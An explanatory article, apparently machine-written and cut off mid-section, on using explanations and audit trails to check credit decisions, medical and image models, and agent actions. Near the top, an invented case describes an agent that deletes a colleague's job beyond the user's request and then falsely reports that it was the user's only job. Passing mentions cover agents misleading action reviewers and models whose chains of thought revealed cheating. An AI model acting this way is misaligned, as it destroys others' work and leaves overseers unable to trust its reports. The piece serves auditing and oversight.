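# Using AI explanations and audit trails to check automated decisions and agent actions

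## What explanations and audit trails are, and what an auditor asks of them

Explanations and audit trails are evidence about how artificial intelligence (AI) systems behave. An explanation is any account of why a system produced an output or took an action. An audit trail is a time-ordered record of inputs, outputs, actions and approvals from which a third party can reconstruct what happened. Auditors use both to check automated decisions, such as the refusal of a loan, and the work of agents. An agent is an AI system that works on a task over many steps by calling tools such as a shell (a program that runs typed commands), a browser or a payment service. A tool call is a single action on something outside the agent, together with its parameters.

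An invented case shows how the pieces of evidence differ. Maya shares a computing cluster with her colleagues. Her job is named emb-07, and a colleague's is named embedding-run. She mentions "the embedding run" to her agent and later types "cancel my job". The agent requests the list of running jobs, deletes embedding-run, and tells Maya that it cancelled the only job under her account.

An auditor who looks into the loss can start with the action log, the list of commands that the agent ran. It shows that the agent requested the job list at 14:02 and deleted embedding-run at 14:03, but not why it picked that job. The agent did state a reason, but the cluster lists a colleague as the job's owner, so the reason is wrong. To check whether the deletion was authorised, the auditor can read Maya's request. She asked the agent to cancel one job, which had to be hers, so the deletion went beyond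 her request whatever the agent's reason was. If the agent had truthfully written that it chose the closest match by name, the auditor would understand the mistake better, but the deletion would still be unauthorised.

The case adapts an incident at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an article about its coding agent, describes an agent that received the instruction "cancel my job", queried the cluster and tried to delete the job with the most similar name.

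### Four kinds of explanation

Tajouri, Meinard and colleagues (2026) note in *Explainability and justification of automatic-decision making* that neither the EU's General Data Protection Regulation nor its AI Act defines "explanation", although both laws require transparency. In technical work, the word covers at least four things, which differ in who produces them and in whether someone computes them from the model or the model writes them.

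Feature attribution is a method that gives each input to a model a share of the credit or blame for one output. An analyst produces it by running software on the model, so it is a computed explanation. Tajouri and colleagues give a small example with a credit model that estimates the probability of default. The applicant has a low income, a stable job and two recent defaults. The model's average output over all applicants is 0.4. The method then assigns +0.2 to the income, +0.3 to the defaults and −0.1 to the job:

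0.4 + 0.2 + 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.8

The score is above the lender's threshold, so the lender refuses the loan. The attribution shows that the defaults raised the score most. Some methods calculate each input's share as a Shapley value, which comes from a game-theory method for dividing a joint gain among players. Others change the inputs slightly, record how the output changes, and fit a simple linear formula to the results. Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026), in *Justifiability and AI*, object that such a formula is valid only close to the one case, just as a straight line that touches a curve at one point cannot follow the whole curve. Two applicants refused by the same model may therefore receive different formulas.

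An interpretable model is simple enough that a person can read its whole rule directly. Here the developer supplies the explanation by building the model that way, and nobody has to compute a separate account afterwards. Another example from Tajouri and colleagues is a credit score with three terms:

score = −0.2 × income − 0.3 × credit history + 0.5 × recent defaults

Anyone can see that defaults raise the score and income lowers it. Short decision trees and lists of rules can be read in the same way. Such models are hard to build for text and images, as Babic and colleagues acknowledge. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, treat "inherently interpretable" as a claim that someone has to verify. Their example is attention, the component of a language model that weights the words of its input. Researchers took those weights for a built-in explanation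 until later work cast doubt on that interpretation.

A chain of thought is the text that a model writes while reasoning, before it answers or acts. Because the model writes it, it is a told explanation rather than a computed one. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) explains that the model first generates the reasoning from the input, then generates the answer from the input and the reasoning together. The reasoning can therefore influence the answer. When a model gives a reason afterwards, as in the message to Maya, it generates that reason from the input and the finished answer, so the reason can't influence the answer. Both are the model's own words about itself, and an auditor should know which one they are reading.

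Inspecting a model's internals means examining the numbers inside the model while it works. This is also a computed explanation, and it requires access that outsiders seldom have. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a method in which researchers look for patterns of activity that correspond to concepts and trace how one pattern leads to the next. They then test their account by changing a pattern and checking how the answer changes. For example, when asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, the model answers Austin. If the researchers replace the internal pattern for Texas with the one for California, the answer changes to Sacramento, which is good evidence that the model used the state as an intermediate step. As of March 2025, the method captured only a fraction of the computation, and a person needed several hours to analyse a prompt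 of a few dozen words.

### Audit trails

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines an *audit log*, in its glossary of security terms, as a chronological record of system activities. Its definition of an *audit trail* adds that the record must be "sufficient to enable the reconstruction and examination of the sequence of events". Maya's action log is therefore a log, but it isn't an audit trail if it lacks her instruction or the job list that the agent received before it chose.

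Audit trails matter more for agents than for models that give one answer to one input. *Transparency in Agentic AI*, a survey by Raza, Radwan and colleagues (2026), argues that an agent's risks depend on its whole course of action and not on a single output. A deletion, for example, may be harmless or disastrous depending on what the agent read earlier. An agent's audit trail is usually based on its transcript, the stored sequence of its instructions, chain of thought, tool calls and results. To serve as evidence in a dispute, the record must also resist tampering and show who authorised each action.

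A transcript contains both events and explanations, which should be treated differently. If the surrounding software wrote the entry for a tool call, that entry is evidence that the call took place. A chain-of-thought entry is evidence that the model wrote those words, but even careful record-keeping can't establish whether they are true.

### What happened, why it happened, and whether the rules allowed it

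An auditor therefore has to distinguish three questions: what happened, why it happened, and whether the rules allowed it. The auditor uses the audit trail to answer the first and an explanation to answer the second. The third depends on a standard from outside the system, because even a perfect record or explanation doesn't contain one.

Finally, philosophers and lawyers distinguish explanation from justification. For Tajouri and colleagues, an explanation describes how a person or system reached a decision, while a justification gives reasons to accept it, in law often by showing that the decision follows established standards. *Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018) reports a narrower use, in which a justification is a reason to believe that a prediction is correct. The difference matters in practice because a lender may correctly predict that an applicant will default and still have used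 information that the law prohibits it from using.

Babic and colleagues similarly distinguish motivating reasons, which explain an act, from normative reasons, which justify it. They imagine an algorithm that allocates donor organs by public criteria, all of them sensible except one that lowers the chances of anyone who drives a red sports car. Nobody should accept that criterion, even though everyone can read it. They conclude from cases like this that explanation is neither necessary nor sufficient for trust, and that a reliable model with a good justification deserves trust even if nobody can explain it.

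That conclusion is convincing where the standard concerns outcomes, such as the distribution of organs among patients, but weaker where it concerns reasons. If a law forbids a lender to consider an applicant's sex, the auditor has to find out what drove the score to tell whether the lender complied. Confirming that the data had no column for sex is not enough, because other columns can stand in for it. For standards of this kind, the auditor needs an explanation to reach a verdict, but the explanation is not itself a verdict.

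Three kinds of standard are common in practice: the law, business policy and, for agents, user intent. Business policy is an organisation's written rules on what staff and systems may do, for whom and under which conditions. User intent is what the user asked for or authorised, as far as the user's own words establish it. Policy and intent can conflict, as when a customer clearly asks for a refund that the shop's rules exclude.

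User intent is the hardest of these to judge, because people ask for things loosely. Anthropic's rules for Claude Code treat whatever the agent chooses on its own as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. A request to "clean up my branches" (parallel versions of a program's code) does not authorise deleting them in bulk, and "can we fix this?" counts as a question, not an order. Under these rules, Maya authorised the agent to end her job, but not to guess which job she meant. The rules also exclude the agent's own account of its actions, because an agent could lead the checker to a wrong decision by writing that the target was certainly its own.

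In *Explainable AI for EU AI Act compliance audits*, Damen, Wiersma and colleagues describe assurance as a statement that raises confidence in a matter "when compared to established criteria". The auditor first asks whether an organisation has designed a suitable control, such as a procedure that lets loan officers see the reasons behind a score and overrule it. The auditor then checks whether the control works in daily use, with logs of decisions and human interventions as the main evidence. Damen and colleagues also warn that explanation methods do not guarantee that a decision is legitimate or unbiased, and that a neat explanation can make staff less watchful.

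### Faithful and merely plausible explanations

An explanation is faithful if it names the factors that actually produced the output, and plausible if people find it convincing. Jacovi and Goldberg insist on the distinction because an explanation can have either property without the other.

When asked for 36 + 59, Claude correctly answers 95. If someone then asks how it found the answer, it describes the method taught in school: add the 6 and the 9, write down the 5, carry the 1. Researchers at Anthropic traced the computation inside the model and found a different method. One path estimates the sum, another works out the last digit, and the model combines the two. Anthropic suggests that the model may have learned to explain sums from human-written text, but had to develop its own way of doing them. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) documents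 the research, which was done on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model of that period.

The danger is that nothing in the text would make a reader suspicious, because the stated method is orderly, familiar, and would give the right answer. Jacovi and Goldberg consider a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation of it. They argue that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, because the judge relies on reasons that played no part in the prediction.

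An explanation that reads as sensible is therefore not shown to be faithful, so researchers test the model instead. For a feature attribution, they delete the inputs that supposedly mattered and see whether the output changes, or keep only those inputs and see whether it stays the same. For an explanation in words, they insert something into the input that changes the answer and check whether the explanation mentions it. Such tests have found chains of thought that omit what drove the answer. Sun cautions that all these tests are indirect. Deleting words can produce an unnatural input on which the model behaves oddly, and there is no independent record of the model's "true" reasoning to compare with. Jacovi and Goldberg recommend treating faithfulness as a matter of degree, so that a method may be faithful enough for one task or type of input and useless for another.

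### Counting the errors of a check

Any check can make two kinds of mistake, and a single accuracy figure doesn't distinguish them. An action reviewer, for example, is a separate model that approves or blocks an agent's proposed action before it runs. Anthropic announced that one would be the default for new Claude Code sessions on several of its plans from 14 August 2026. Suppose a reviewer examines 100 proposed actions, of which 10 are unauthorised and 90 acceptable.

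| | Reviewer blocks | Reviewer approves | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised actions | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Acceptable actions | 9 | 81 | 90 |

The false-negative rate is the share of harmful or unauthorised cases that a check lets through, here 2 out of 10, or 20%. The false-positive rate is the share of acceptable cases that it wrongly flags or blocks, here 9 out of 90, or 10%. The reviewer decided 89 of the 100 cases correctly. A reviewer that approved everything would decide 90 correctly, but its false-negative rate would be 100%.

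Lowering one rate usually raises the other, because a stricter reviewer misses fewer unauthorised actions but blocks more acceptable ones. In the table, more than half of the blocked actions (9 of 17) were acceptable, even though the false-positive rate is only 10%, because acceptable actions are much more common than unauthorised ones. The same arithmetic applies when a city searches for a few fraudulent claims among many honest ones. Someone also has to decide which of the 100 actions were unauthorised before filling in the table, and that again requires a standard.

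### Three uses

Organisations use explanations and audit trails in three ways. One is to audit automated decisions, where the auditor asks whether the reasons behind a decision meet a standard, usually a law or a public commitment to fairness. Examples include credit refusals and the welfare fraud scores of Rotterdam and Amsterdam.

Explanations can also help people find risks that nobody specified in advance, by exposing a factor that a model relied on and that a person may recognise as wrong. Examples are medical and image models that learned a wrong rule, a language model that researchers trained with a hidden objective, and models whose chains of thought revealed that they were cheating. False-negative rates are hard to estimate because, unless researchers planted the flaws themselves, no one knows how many there were to find.

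Checking an agent's actions means comparing what it did, or is about to do, with the user's intent and business policy. For example, a coding agent's actions can be compared with the user's request, and a customer-service agent's actions with company policy. A reconstruction of two agent incidents shows what investigators can recover after the damage is done, and work on tamper-resistant records addresses the evidence they would need.

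## Credit refusals: reasons computed from a scoring model

In the United States and the European Union, people have a legal right to learn why a lender turned them down. Many lenders decide with a scoring model, so they have to compute the reasons from that model. Applicants can use the reasons to correct a mistake or improve their chances next time, and regulators can use them as evidence of how the lender decides.

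### The duty to give reasons in the United States

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act prohibits discrimination in lending on grounds such as race and sex. Regulation B, which implements the Act, requires a lender to notify applicants of its decision within 30 days of receiving a complete application. A lender that refuses credit must give specific reasons or tell the applicant of the right to ask for them. A BankersOnline forum thread, *Reg B adverse action*, quotes the rule, which calls for the "principal reason(s)" for the refusal. Under the rule, a lender can't just say that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score or that it followed its internal standards.

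The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal agency responsible for Regulation B, explains how lenders should choose the reasons in its official *Comment for 1002.9*. The reasons must "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". This amounts to a legal requirement that the reasons be faithful to how the decision was made. A lender must name a principal reason even if it looks strange. For example, if the age of an applicant's car was a principal reason for her low score, the lender must name it, even if she can't see what it has to do with repaying a loan. If a single fact such as a bankruptcy leads to automatic refusal, the lender must name it.

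However, the lender doesn't have to describe how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so "length of residence" is enough. According to the comments, the lender doesn't have to give a set number of reasons, but more than four are unlikely to help. The lender can't simply pass on the key factors that come with an outside agency's credit score, because those explain the score, not the lender's decision.

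In 2022 the CFPB stated in Circular 2022-03 that lenders must give specific reasons for refusing credit even when they rely on complex algorithms. In Circular 2023-03 it warned lenders not to choose a reason from a sample form if it was not the real reason. The agency withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, and its *Withdrawn Guidance* still listed them in June 2026. NCLC (2025), a consumer-law organisation, counts 67 documents withdrawn that day and explains how lawyers can still use them in litigation. Venable's *CFPB Withdraws Guidance Documents* (2025) reports that the agency called the withdrawal "not necessarily final".

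The duty still applies after the withdrawal because the Act, Regulation B and the official comments remain. The CFPB was still publishing the comments in August 2026. They contain no exception for complex models, so a lender that can't find out which factors drove a refusal can't comply. Applicants have lost only the CFPB's explicit statement of this.

### Computing the reasons with Shapley values

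Some lenders score applicants with a table of points, which is an interpretable model. They can find the reasons for a refusal by comparing the applicant's points for each factor with other people's. The CFPB's comments describe two ways to do this. The lender may name the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average for applicants who only just passed, or it may use the average for all applicants instead. Other methods are acceptable if they produce substantially similar results.

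In a more complex model, the effect of one factor can depend on another, so there are no separate points to compare. Shapley values offer a way to divide the total effect among the factors. The analyst chooses a reference applicant and replaces that person's data with the refused applicant's, one input at a time, noting how the output changes. The order of the replacements can affect the result, so the analyst takes the average over all possible orders. For input i, the Shapley value φᵢ is:

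φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of inputs that does not contain i, including the empty set. There are n inputs, and |S| is the number in S. v(S) is the model's output when the inputs in S have the refused applicant's values and the others have the reference applicant's values. The second bracket is the change in output when input i switches from the reference applicant's value to the refused applicant's. The first bracket is a weight equal to the share of all orderings of the n inputs in which exactly the inputs in S come before i.

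Suppose a model has two inputs, debt and the length of the credit file. It gives the reference applicant an approval probability of 0.70. With the refused applicant's debt alone, the probability falls to 0.50. With her short credit file alone it falls to 0.60, and with both it falls to 0.30. There are two possible orders, each with a weight of one half:

debt = ½ × (0.50 − 0.70) + ½ × (0.30 − 0.60) = −0.25

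file length = ½ × (0.60 − 0.70) + ½ × (0.30 − 0.50) = −0.15

The two values sum to −0.40, the difference between 0.30 and 0.70. Alone, the debt would lower the score by 0.20 and the short file by 0.10. Having both lowers it by a further 0.10, which the method divides equally between them. The lender would list debt as the first reason and file length as the second.

That ranking depends on the choice of reference applicant. A second reference applicant has the same long credit file as the first but owes nearly as much as the refused applicant. Both columns of the table use the same model.

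| Data taken from the refused applicant | First reference applicant | Second reference applicant |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.70 | 0.56 |
| Debt only | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| File length only | 0.60 | 0.36 |
| Both | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| **Shapley value of debt** | −0.25 | −0.06 |
| **Shapley value of file length** | −0.15 | −0.20 |

File length is now the main reason. Both rankings are true, but they are based on comparisons with different people. The first explains why the applicant scored lower than someone with little debt and a long file, and the second explains why she scored lower than someone with similar debt.

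The same issue arises under Regulation B. The CFPB's comments let a lender compare an applicant with those who only just passed or with the average applicant. For a points table, where the factors add up, these two comparisons give the same results as Shapley values with two different reference groups. Applicants who only just passed may differ a great deal from the average applicant, so two lenders with identical models could lawfully send the same person different principal reasons. The comments don't require a lender to tell the applicant which comparison it used, so an auditor who wants to check the reasons has to find out.

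Each added input doubles the number of combinations, so 30 inputs produce more than a billion. Software therefore usually estimates the values or uses shortcuts that work for particular kinds of model. Some combinations describe unrealistic applicants, such as a 20-year-old with a 25-year credit history, and the model's output for them may mean little.

### The Apple Card investigation

In November 2019 the software developer David Heinemeier Hansson complained on Twitter about the Apple Card. Goldman Sachs, which issued the card, had offered him 20 times his wife's credit limit, although the couple filed joint tax returns and her credit score was higher. According to Banking Dive, he told reporters that the companies had handed credit assessment to "a black box". After others made similar complaints, the New York State Department of Financial Services (DFS) opened an investigation.

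DFS looked for two kinds of discrimination. Disparate treatment means that a lender deliberately judges people differently because of a trait such as sex. Disparate impact means that a seemingly neutral rule produces worse results for one group without sufficient justification. Investigators analysed underwriting data for nearly 400,000 New York applicants, read thousands of pages of records and interviewed applicants and witnesses.

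The regulator's March 2021 report found no unlawful discrimination of either kind. According to Goodwin's *New York DFS Finds Credit Card Underwriter Not in Violation of ECOA* (2021), women and men with similar credit characteristics had similar outcomes, and the regulator found no sign of a policy to give women lower limits. Orrick's *NYDFS finds credit card underwriting showed no evidence of wrongdoing* (2021) adds that the bank had a programme to ensure that its model didn't use prohibited characteristics.

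DFS also asked the bank to explain its decisions about the people who had complained. FindKnowDo's *NYDFS Vindicates Apple Card in Investigation on Discrimination Claims* reports that the bank named lawful factors for each one, such as credit score, debt, income and the share of available credit in use. DFS concluded that the decisions were "explainable, lawful, and consistent with the Bank's credit policy".

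DFS was less satisfied with how the companies had communicated with customers. Poor customer service and a perceived lack of transparency had undermined customers' trust, and approved applicants had to wait six months before they could appeal their credit terms. The companies changed that policy during the investigation. Linda Lacewell, the head of DFS, added that people who use a spouse's account may wrongly assume they share the spouse's credit profile.

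VentureBeat's *Goldman explains Apple Card algorithmic rejections including bankruptcies* (2020) describes how an applicant might see a credit score of 716 and then be refused based on a score of 682. Both scores came from the same credit report, but the bank used a different formula from the one behind the score the applicant saw. Some customers reported being approved with a score of 620, while others reported being refused with scores above 660, the level Apple described as favourable. Goldman's rules reportedly formed a "pretty simple decision tree". That would be an interpretable model, but applicants couldn't interpret it because the bank gave no clear answer about its structure.

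The bank could therefore explain individual decisions to a regulator, even though its customers had found them baffling. But the explanations did not settle whether the bank had discriminated, and DFS needed the data on nearly 400,000 people to determine that.

### The settlement with Earnest

The Massachusetts attorney general alleged that Earnest Operations, a student loan company, had failed in both its treatment of groups and the accuracy of its reasons. Earnest agreed in July 2025 to pay $2.5 million. It had used AI underwriting models since 2014 in a three-stage process with "knockout rules", which end an application automatically, according to ABA Banking Journal's *Mass. AG reaches settlement with student loan firm for $2.5M* (2025).

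*AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender* (Massachusetts Attorney General's Office, 2025) alleges that the use of the Cohort Default Rate in a model made Black and Hispanic applicants more likely than white applicants to be penalized in approvals and loan terms. The Cohort Default Rate is the average rate of loan defaults associated with a particular college or university. A good explanation can expose this kind of factor, and an applicant who learned of it might ask why her chances depended on whether other students at her college had repaid their loans. However, she could not have learned from her own letter that the factor affected some racial groups more than others.

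The office also alleged that Earnest used a knockout rule to refuse applicants because of their immigration status. It accused Earnest of sending inaccurate refusal notices, which kept applicants from understanding their creditworthiness, and of never testing its models for disparate impact. The case ended in a settlement, so these remain allegations. Earnest agreed to stop using both the default rate and the immigration rule, adopt written policies on its use of AI, and report regularly to the office.

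The attorney general relied on both state and federal law, and the federal basis has since weakened. In April 2026 the CFPB published a rule, effective 21 July 2026, that removes the "effects test" from Regulation B. That test was the basis for disparate-impact claims, which treat unequal results alone as discrimination. The agency had not denied that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act supports such claims in nearly 50 years, according to Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* (2026), and most of the roughly 64,500 public comments opposed the rule. Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026) cautions that it is still unclear whether courts will agree with the agency. The duty to give reasons is not among the rule's main changes, so US lenders must still explain each refusal.

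### The right to an explanation in the European Union

In the leading European case, a mobile phone operator in Austria refused a €10-a-month contract to a woman called CK in the court papers. It refused because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found her not creditworthy. Under Article 15 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), people subject to automated decisions can demand "meaningful information about the logic involved". The Austrian data protection authority ordered the agency to provide this information. The agency went to court, arguing that a trade secret protected it from disclosing more than it already had.

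The agency had given CK little useful information. It gave her a score and said it had weighted certain socio-demographic data about her equally. The score indicated very good credit standing, although the operator had refused her for insufficient credit standing. An Austrian federal court found in 2019 that the agency had broken the law, but the City of Vienna declined to enforce the judgment. CK then sued the city.

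The Vienna court hearing this dispute appointed an expert to determine what the agency should disclose. The expert asked for CK's data, the mathematical formula, the value assigned to her for each factor, and the intervals within which different data received the same value. The expert also wanted the agency to list the scores that the same calculation had produced in the six months before and after hers, so that CK could check the information. The court then asked the Court of Justice how much of this the GDPR required.

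In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (February 2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that CK had a right to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. She must be able to understand which of her data the agency used and how, so that she can contest the decision. Neither a complex formula alone nor a detailed description of every step is enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. The agency must still explain the calculation, however complicated it is. If the agency gave CK one result and the operator another, it must also explain the difference.

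The Court suggested that it could be enough to tell people how far a change in their data would have altered the result. Suppose the lender in the earlier example approves anyone with a probability of at least 0.55. The refused applicant would have reached 0.60 and received the loan if she had had the first reference applicant's lower debt. She would have reached only 0.50 with the longer credit file and her own debt. If the lender told her this, she would know that reducing her debt to that level would have been enough to get the loan, but a longer file alone would not. She could not learn this from a US notice that lists "debt" and "length of credit file".

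The Court ruled that an agency that considers information a trade secret must hand it to the data protection authority or the court, which then decides how much the applicant may see. The same applies to other people's personal data, such as the comparison scores that the expert wanted. Austrian law generally denied access whenever it would compromise a trade secret, and the judgment rules that out. In its press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the Court notes that it does not decide the dispute itself, so the Vienna court had to apply these principles to CK's case.

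PPC Land's *Statistical credit score inputs fall outside GDPR, Austrian court rules* (2026) reports that in June 2026 Austria's highest administrative court ruled in another credit-scoring case that the macroeconomic statistics an agency feeds into its scoring algorithm are not, on their own, personal data. The court overturned an order to hand them over. An applicant may therefore learn how her own data affected her score without receiving the general statistics behind it.

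Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a second right. When an organisation bases a decision on certain high-risk AI systems, including those that assess creditworthiness, a person significantly affected by the decision can demand clear and meaningful explanations of the system's role and of the decision's main elements. The GDPR's right covers only decisions made solely by automated means, while Article 86 can also apply when a loan officer makes the final decision with the help of a score. Article 86 applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the same right.

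It is uncertain when Article 86 starts to apply. The Act originally set 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law of 2026, postponed the obligations for credit-scoring systems to 2 December 2027, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* by the Slovenian regulator AKOS. However, the postponement covers Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, according to SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI*, and Article 86 is in a different chapter. On a literal reading, Article 86 has therefore applied since August 2026. A lender could argue that the rules for classifying a system as high-risk are also postponed, so Article 86 covers no systems until December 2027. Until a court or an official text resolves this, the GDPR gives refused applicants a firmer legal basis.

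### What the reasons can prove

Reasons are useful for finding errors in individual cases. If a letter cites missed payments and the applicant has never missed one, either her record or the explanation is wrong, and she can dispute it. Reasons can also reveal a factor that shouldn't have counted, such as the default rate at her college. They can also conflict with other evidence, as when CK was refused for poor credit and then received a very good score.

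Discrimination is harder to detect this way, because it may be visible only across many decisions. For example, a lender might receive applications from 100 men and 100 women, approve everyone with a long credit file and refuse everyone with a short one.

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Long file, approved | 80 | 50 |
| Short file, refused | 20 | 50 |

All 70 refused applicants receive the same reason, a short credit file, and it is true in every case. An auditor who compares only men and women with files of similar length also finds no difference between them. The gap appears in the overall approval rates, 80% for men and 50% for women.

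The gap doesn't prove unlawful discrimination, since people with long files may be more likely to repay. But it is a reason for the auditor to check whether file length predicts repayment equally well for both sexes, and whether another factor would predict it as well with a smaller gap. The reported Apple Card finding concerned women and men with similar credit characteristics, so it doesn't rule out such a gap. DFS warned that the data behind a credit model "can perpetuate unintended biased outcomes", even when the lender breaks no law.

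Such comparisons require data on applicants' group membership, which lenders often don't have. Outside mortgage lending, Regulation B generally forbids lenders to ask applicants about race or sex, so auditors may have to estimate these from other data. Public bodies face similar questions when they test welfare fraud scores for bias.

A more basic problem is that the firm under audit usually produces the reasons, and it can make them show no sign of discrimination while the model continues to discriminate. Auditors therefore need access to the model and the data, so that they can run the model on an applicant's record, recompute the reasons with a reference applicant of their own choice, and compare approval rates between groups. DFS had the bank's underwriting data, so it could do much more than read refusal letters. In Europe, the GDPR entitles data protection authorities to all the information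 they need for their work, and after the Dun & Bradstreet judgment a firm can't cite trade secrecy to withhold relevant information from them.

Access is useful only if it covers the calculation the firm actually used. The score CK received did not match the assessment that led to her being refused the contract. An auditor who tested only the disclosed calculation might have found it sound.

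## Medical and image models: explanations that exposed a wrong rule

Medical and image models can go wrong in ways that nobody has listed, whereas an auditor of credit decisions can start from what the law prohibits, such as using an applicant's sex. A model may learn to rely on a cue that accompanied the right answer in its training data but has no real connection with the task, which researchers call a shortcut or a spurious correlation. Testing the model on more data from the same source doesn't reveal the shortcut, because the cue is there too and the predictions come out right, but an explanation of those predictions sometimes does.

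### Asthma and the risk of dying from pneumonia

In the mid-1990s, a large research project compared methods for predicting which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler statistical method. The AUC is the probability that a model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen survivor, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

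The researchers nevertheless decided that the networks were too risky for real patients. Another method in the study produced readable rules, one of which was that patients with asthma had a lower risk of dying from pneumonia. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) explained where the rule came from. Hospitals usually sent asthmatics with pneumonia straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. The rule was true of the data, but a hospital that used it to decide whom to send home would have denied asthmatics the intensive care that lowered their risk.

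The researchers assumed that the neural networks had also learned that asthma lowers the risk. They could have fixed this, for example by retraining the networks on data without asthmatics, but they worried about what else the networks might have learned. If pregnant women had also received unusually intensive care, for instance, a network might recommend sending them home too. The project chose logistic regression instead. That model had learned the same pattern about asthma, but the researchers could see the weight on asthma and change it by hand.

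Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the project's datasets with a newer kind of interpretable model. The dataset covered 14,199 patients, of whom 10.86% died, and had 46 inputs for each, such as age, blood pressure and X-ray findings. They trained their models on 9,847 patients and tested them on the other 4,352.

| Model | AUC | Readable? |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.843 | Yes |
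| Random forest (many decision trees combined) | 0.846 | No |
| Boosted trees (trees that correct earlier ones) | 0.849 | No |
| Generalised additive model | 0.854 | Yes |
| Generalised additive model with pairs of inputs | 0.858 | Yes |

The differences are small, but on this task the hospital would have lost no accuracy by choosing a readable model. The comparison didn't include a new neural network, but the networks of the 1990s had beaten logistic regression on this dataset by about 0.02, which would put them roughly level with the best model in the table.

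### How a generalised additive model works

A generalised additive model adds up one contribution per input. For a risk of death p, it has the form:

ln[p / (1 − p)] = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₙ(xₙ)

The left side is the log-odds, the logarithm of the chance of dying divided by the chance of surviving. β₀ is a constant, and each f is a curve that a person can plot and read. In the pneumonia model, the curve for age is flat at about −0.27 until 50, crosses zero at about 70 and reaches +0.35 at 86. A yes-or-no input such as asthma has two values instead of a curve. The most accurate version also has ten terms for pairs of inputs, such as age and cancer, which a reader can inspect as coloured grids. Apart from these pairs, each input contributes the same amount whatever the others are, so there is no need to average over the orders in which inputs could be added, as Shapley values do.

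Suppose a patient's risk is 10% before the model takes asthma into account. Her log-odds are ln(0.1/0.9) = −2.197. If the asthma term is −0.5, a value chosen for illustration, the calculation is:

−2.197 − 0.5 = −2.697

p = 1 / (1 + e^2.697) = 0.063

The negative asthma term lowers her predicted risk from 10% to about 6.3%. A doctor who sees the term can delete it, which returns her predicted risk to 10%, or change its value. A value of +0.5 would raise her predicted risk to about 15.5%. The right value has to come from medical knowledge, because the data mostly describe asthmatics who received intensive care.

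Deleting the asthma term may not remove the whole effect, because the inputs also include wheezing and chronic lung disease, which can occur with asthma. Suppose wheezing has a term of −0.2 because many of the wheezing patients were asthmatics in intensive care. After the deletion, the model still predicts a risk of only 8.3% for a wheezing asthmatic whose risk would be 10% without either term. If the developers instead remove asthma from the data and retrain, the wheezing term may become even more negative, because wheezing would then help identify the patients who received that care. Caruana and colleagues warn that adding or removing correlated inputs changes the remaining curves, and that nobody should interpret the curves as causal. After an edit, the expert therefore needs to check the predictions for asthmatics as a group.

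The curves also revealed problems that the original project had missed. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain both appeared to lower the risk of death, and Caruana and colleagues suspected that these patients, too, had received earlier or more intensive care. The curve for heart rate had an odd shape because 91% of patients had a recorded rate of zero. Hospital staff had apparently entered every normal rate as zero.

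In a keynote two years later, Caruana (2017) described a hypothetical model that was trained on a million patients and had an AUC of 0.95. He said a hospital could not safely use it unless a human expert could understand and edit it first. Amsterdam later chose an interpretable model for its welfare fraud scores.

### The horse classifier

An image model's inputs are thousands of pixels, with no input called "asthma" that an expert can look up. Feature attribution can still score each pixel and display the scores as a heatmap. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues used layer-wise relevance propagation in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (2019). This method divides the model's output among the parts of the model that produced it, in proportion to their contributions. It then repeats the division layer by layer until it reaches the pixels, whose scores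 add up to the output.

Researchers compared a neural network with an older type of model, a Fisher vector classifier, on a public collection of 9,963 photographs. The two recognised horses almost equally well, with average precision of 81.6% and 80.5% respectively. But the network's heatmap highlighted the horse and rider, while the older classifier's highlighted the lower left corner, where the researchers found a copyright tag. About a fifth of the horse pictures had one, and researchers had used the collection as a benchmark for years without noticing.

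The team then edited the pictures to check the explanation. When they removed the tag from a picture of a horse, the older classifier no longer recognised the horse, while the network's output hardly changed. When they added the tag to a photograph of a sports car, the older classifier's output changed from "car" to "horse". Researchers call such models Clever Hans predictors, after a horse that seemed to understand questions but, as *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) recounts, relied on the questioner's facial expressions.

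The researchers first saw the tag in individual heatmaps. Checking heatmaps one at a time takes too long for a large collection, so they also developed Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy), which sorts them into groups. The software shrinks all heatmaps for a class to the same size and links each one to those most similar to it. Table W records each linked pair as 1 and every other pair as 0. A second table, D, has each heatmap's number of links on its diagonal. The number of zero eigenvalues of L = D − W equals the number of completely separate groups. Real groups usually overlap slightly, so analysts look for a few eigenvalues near zero followed by a sudden jump. They then inspect examples from each group.

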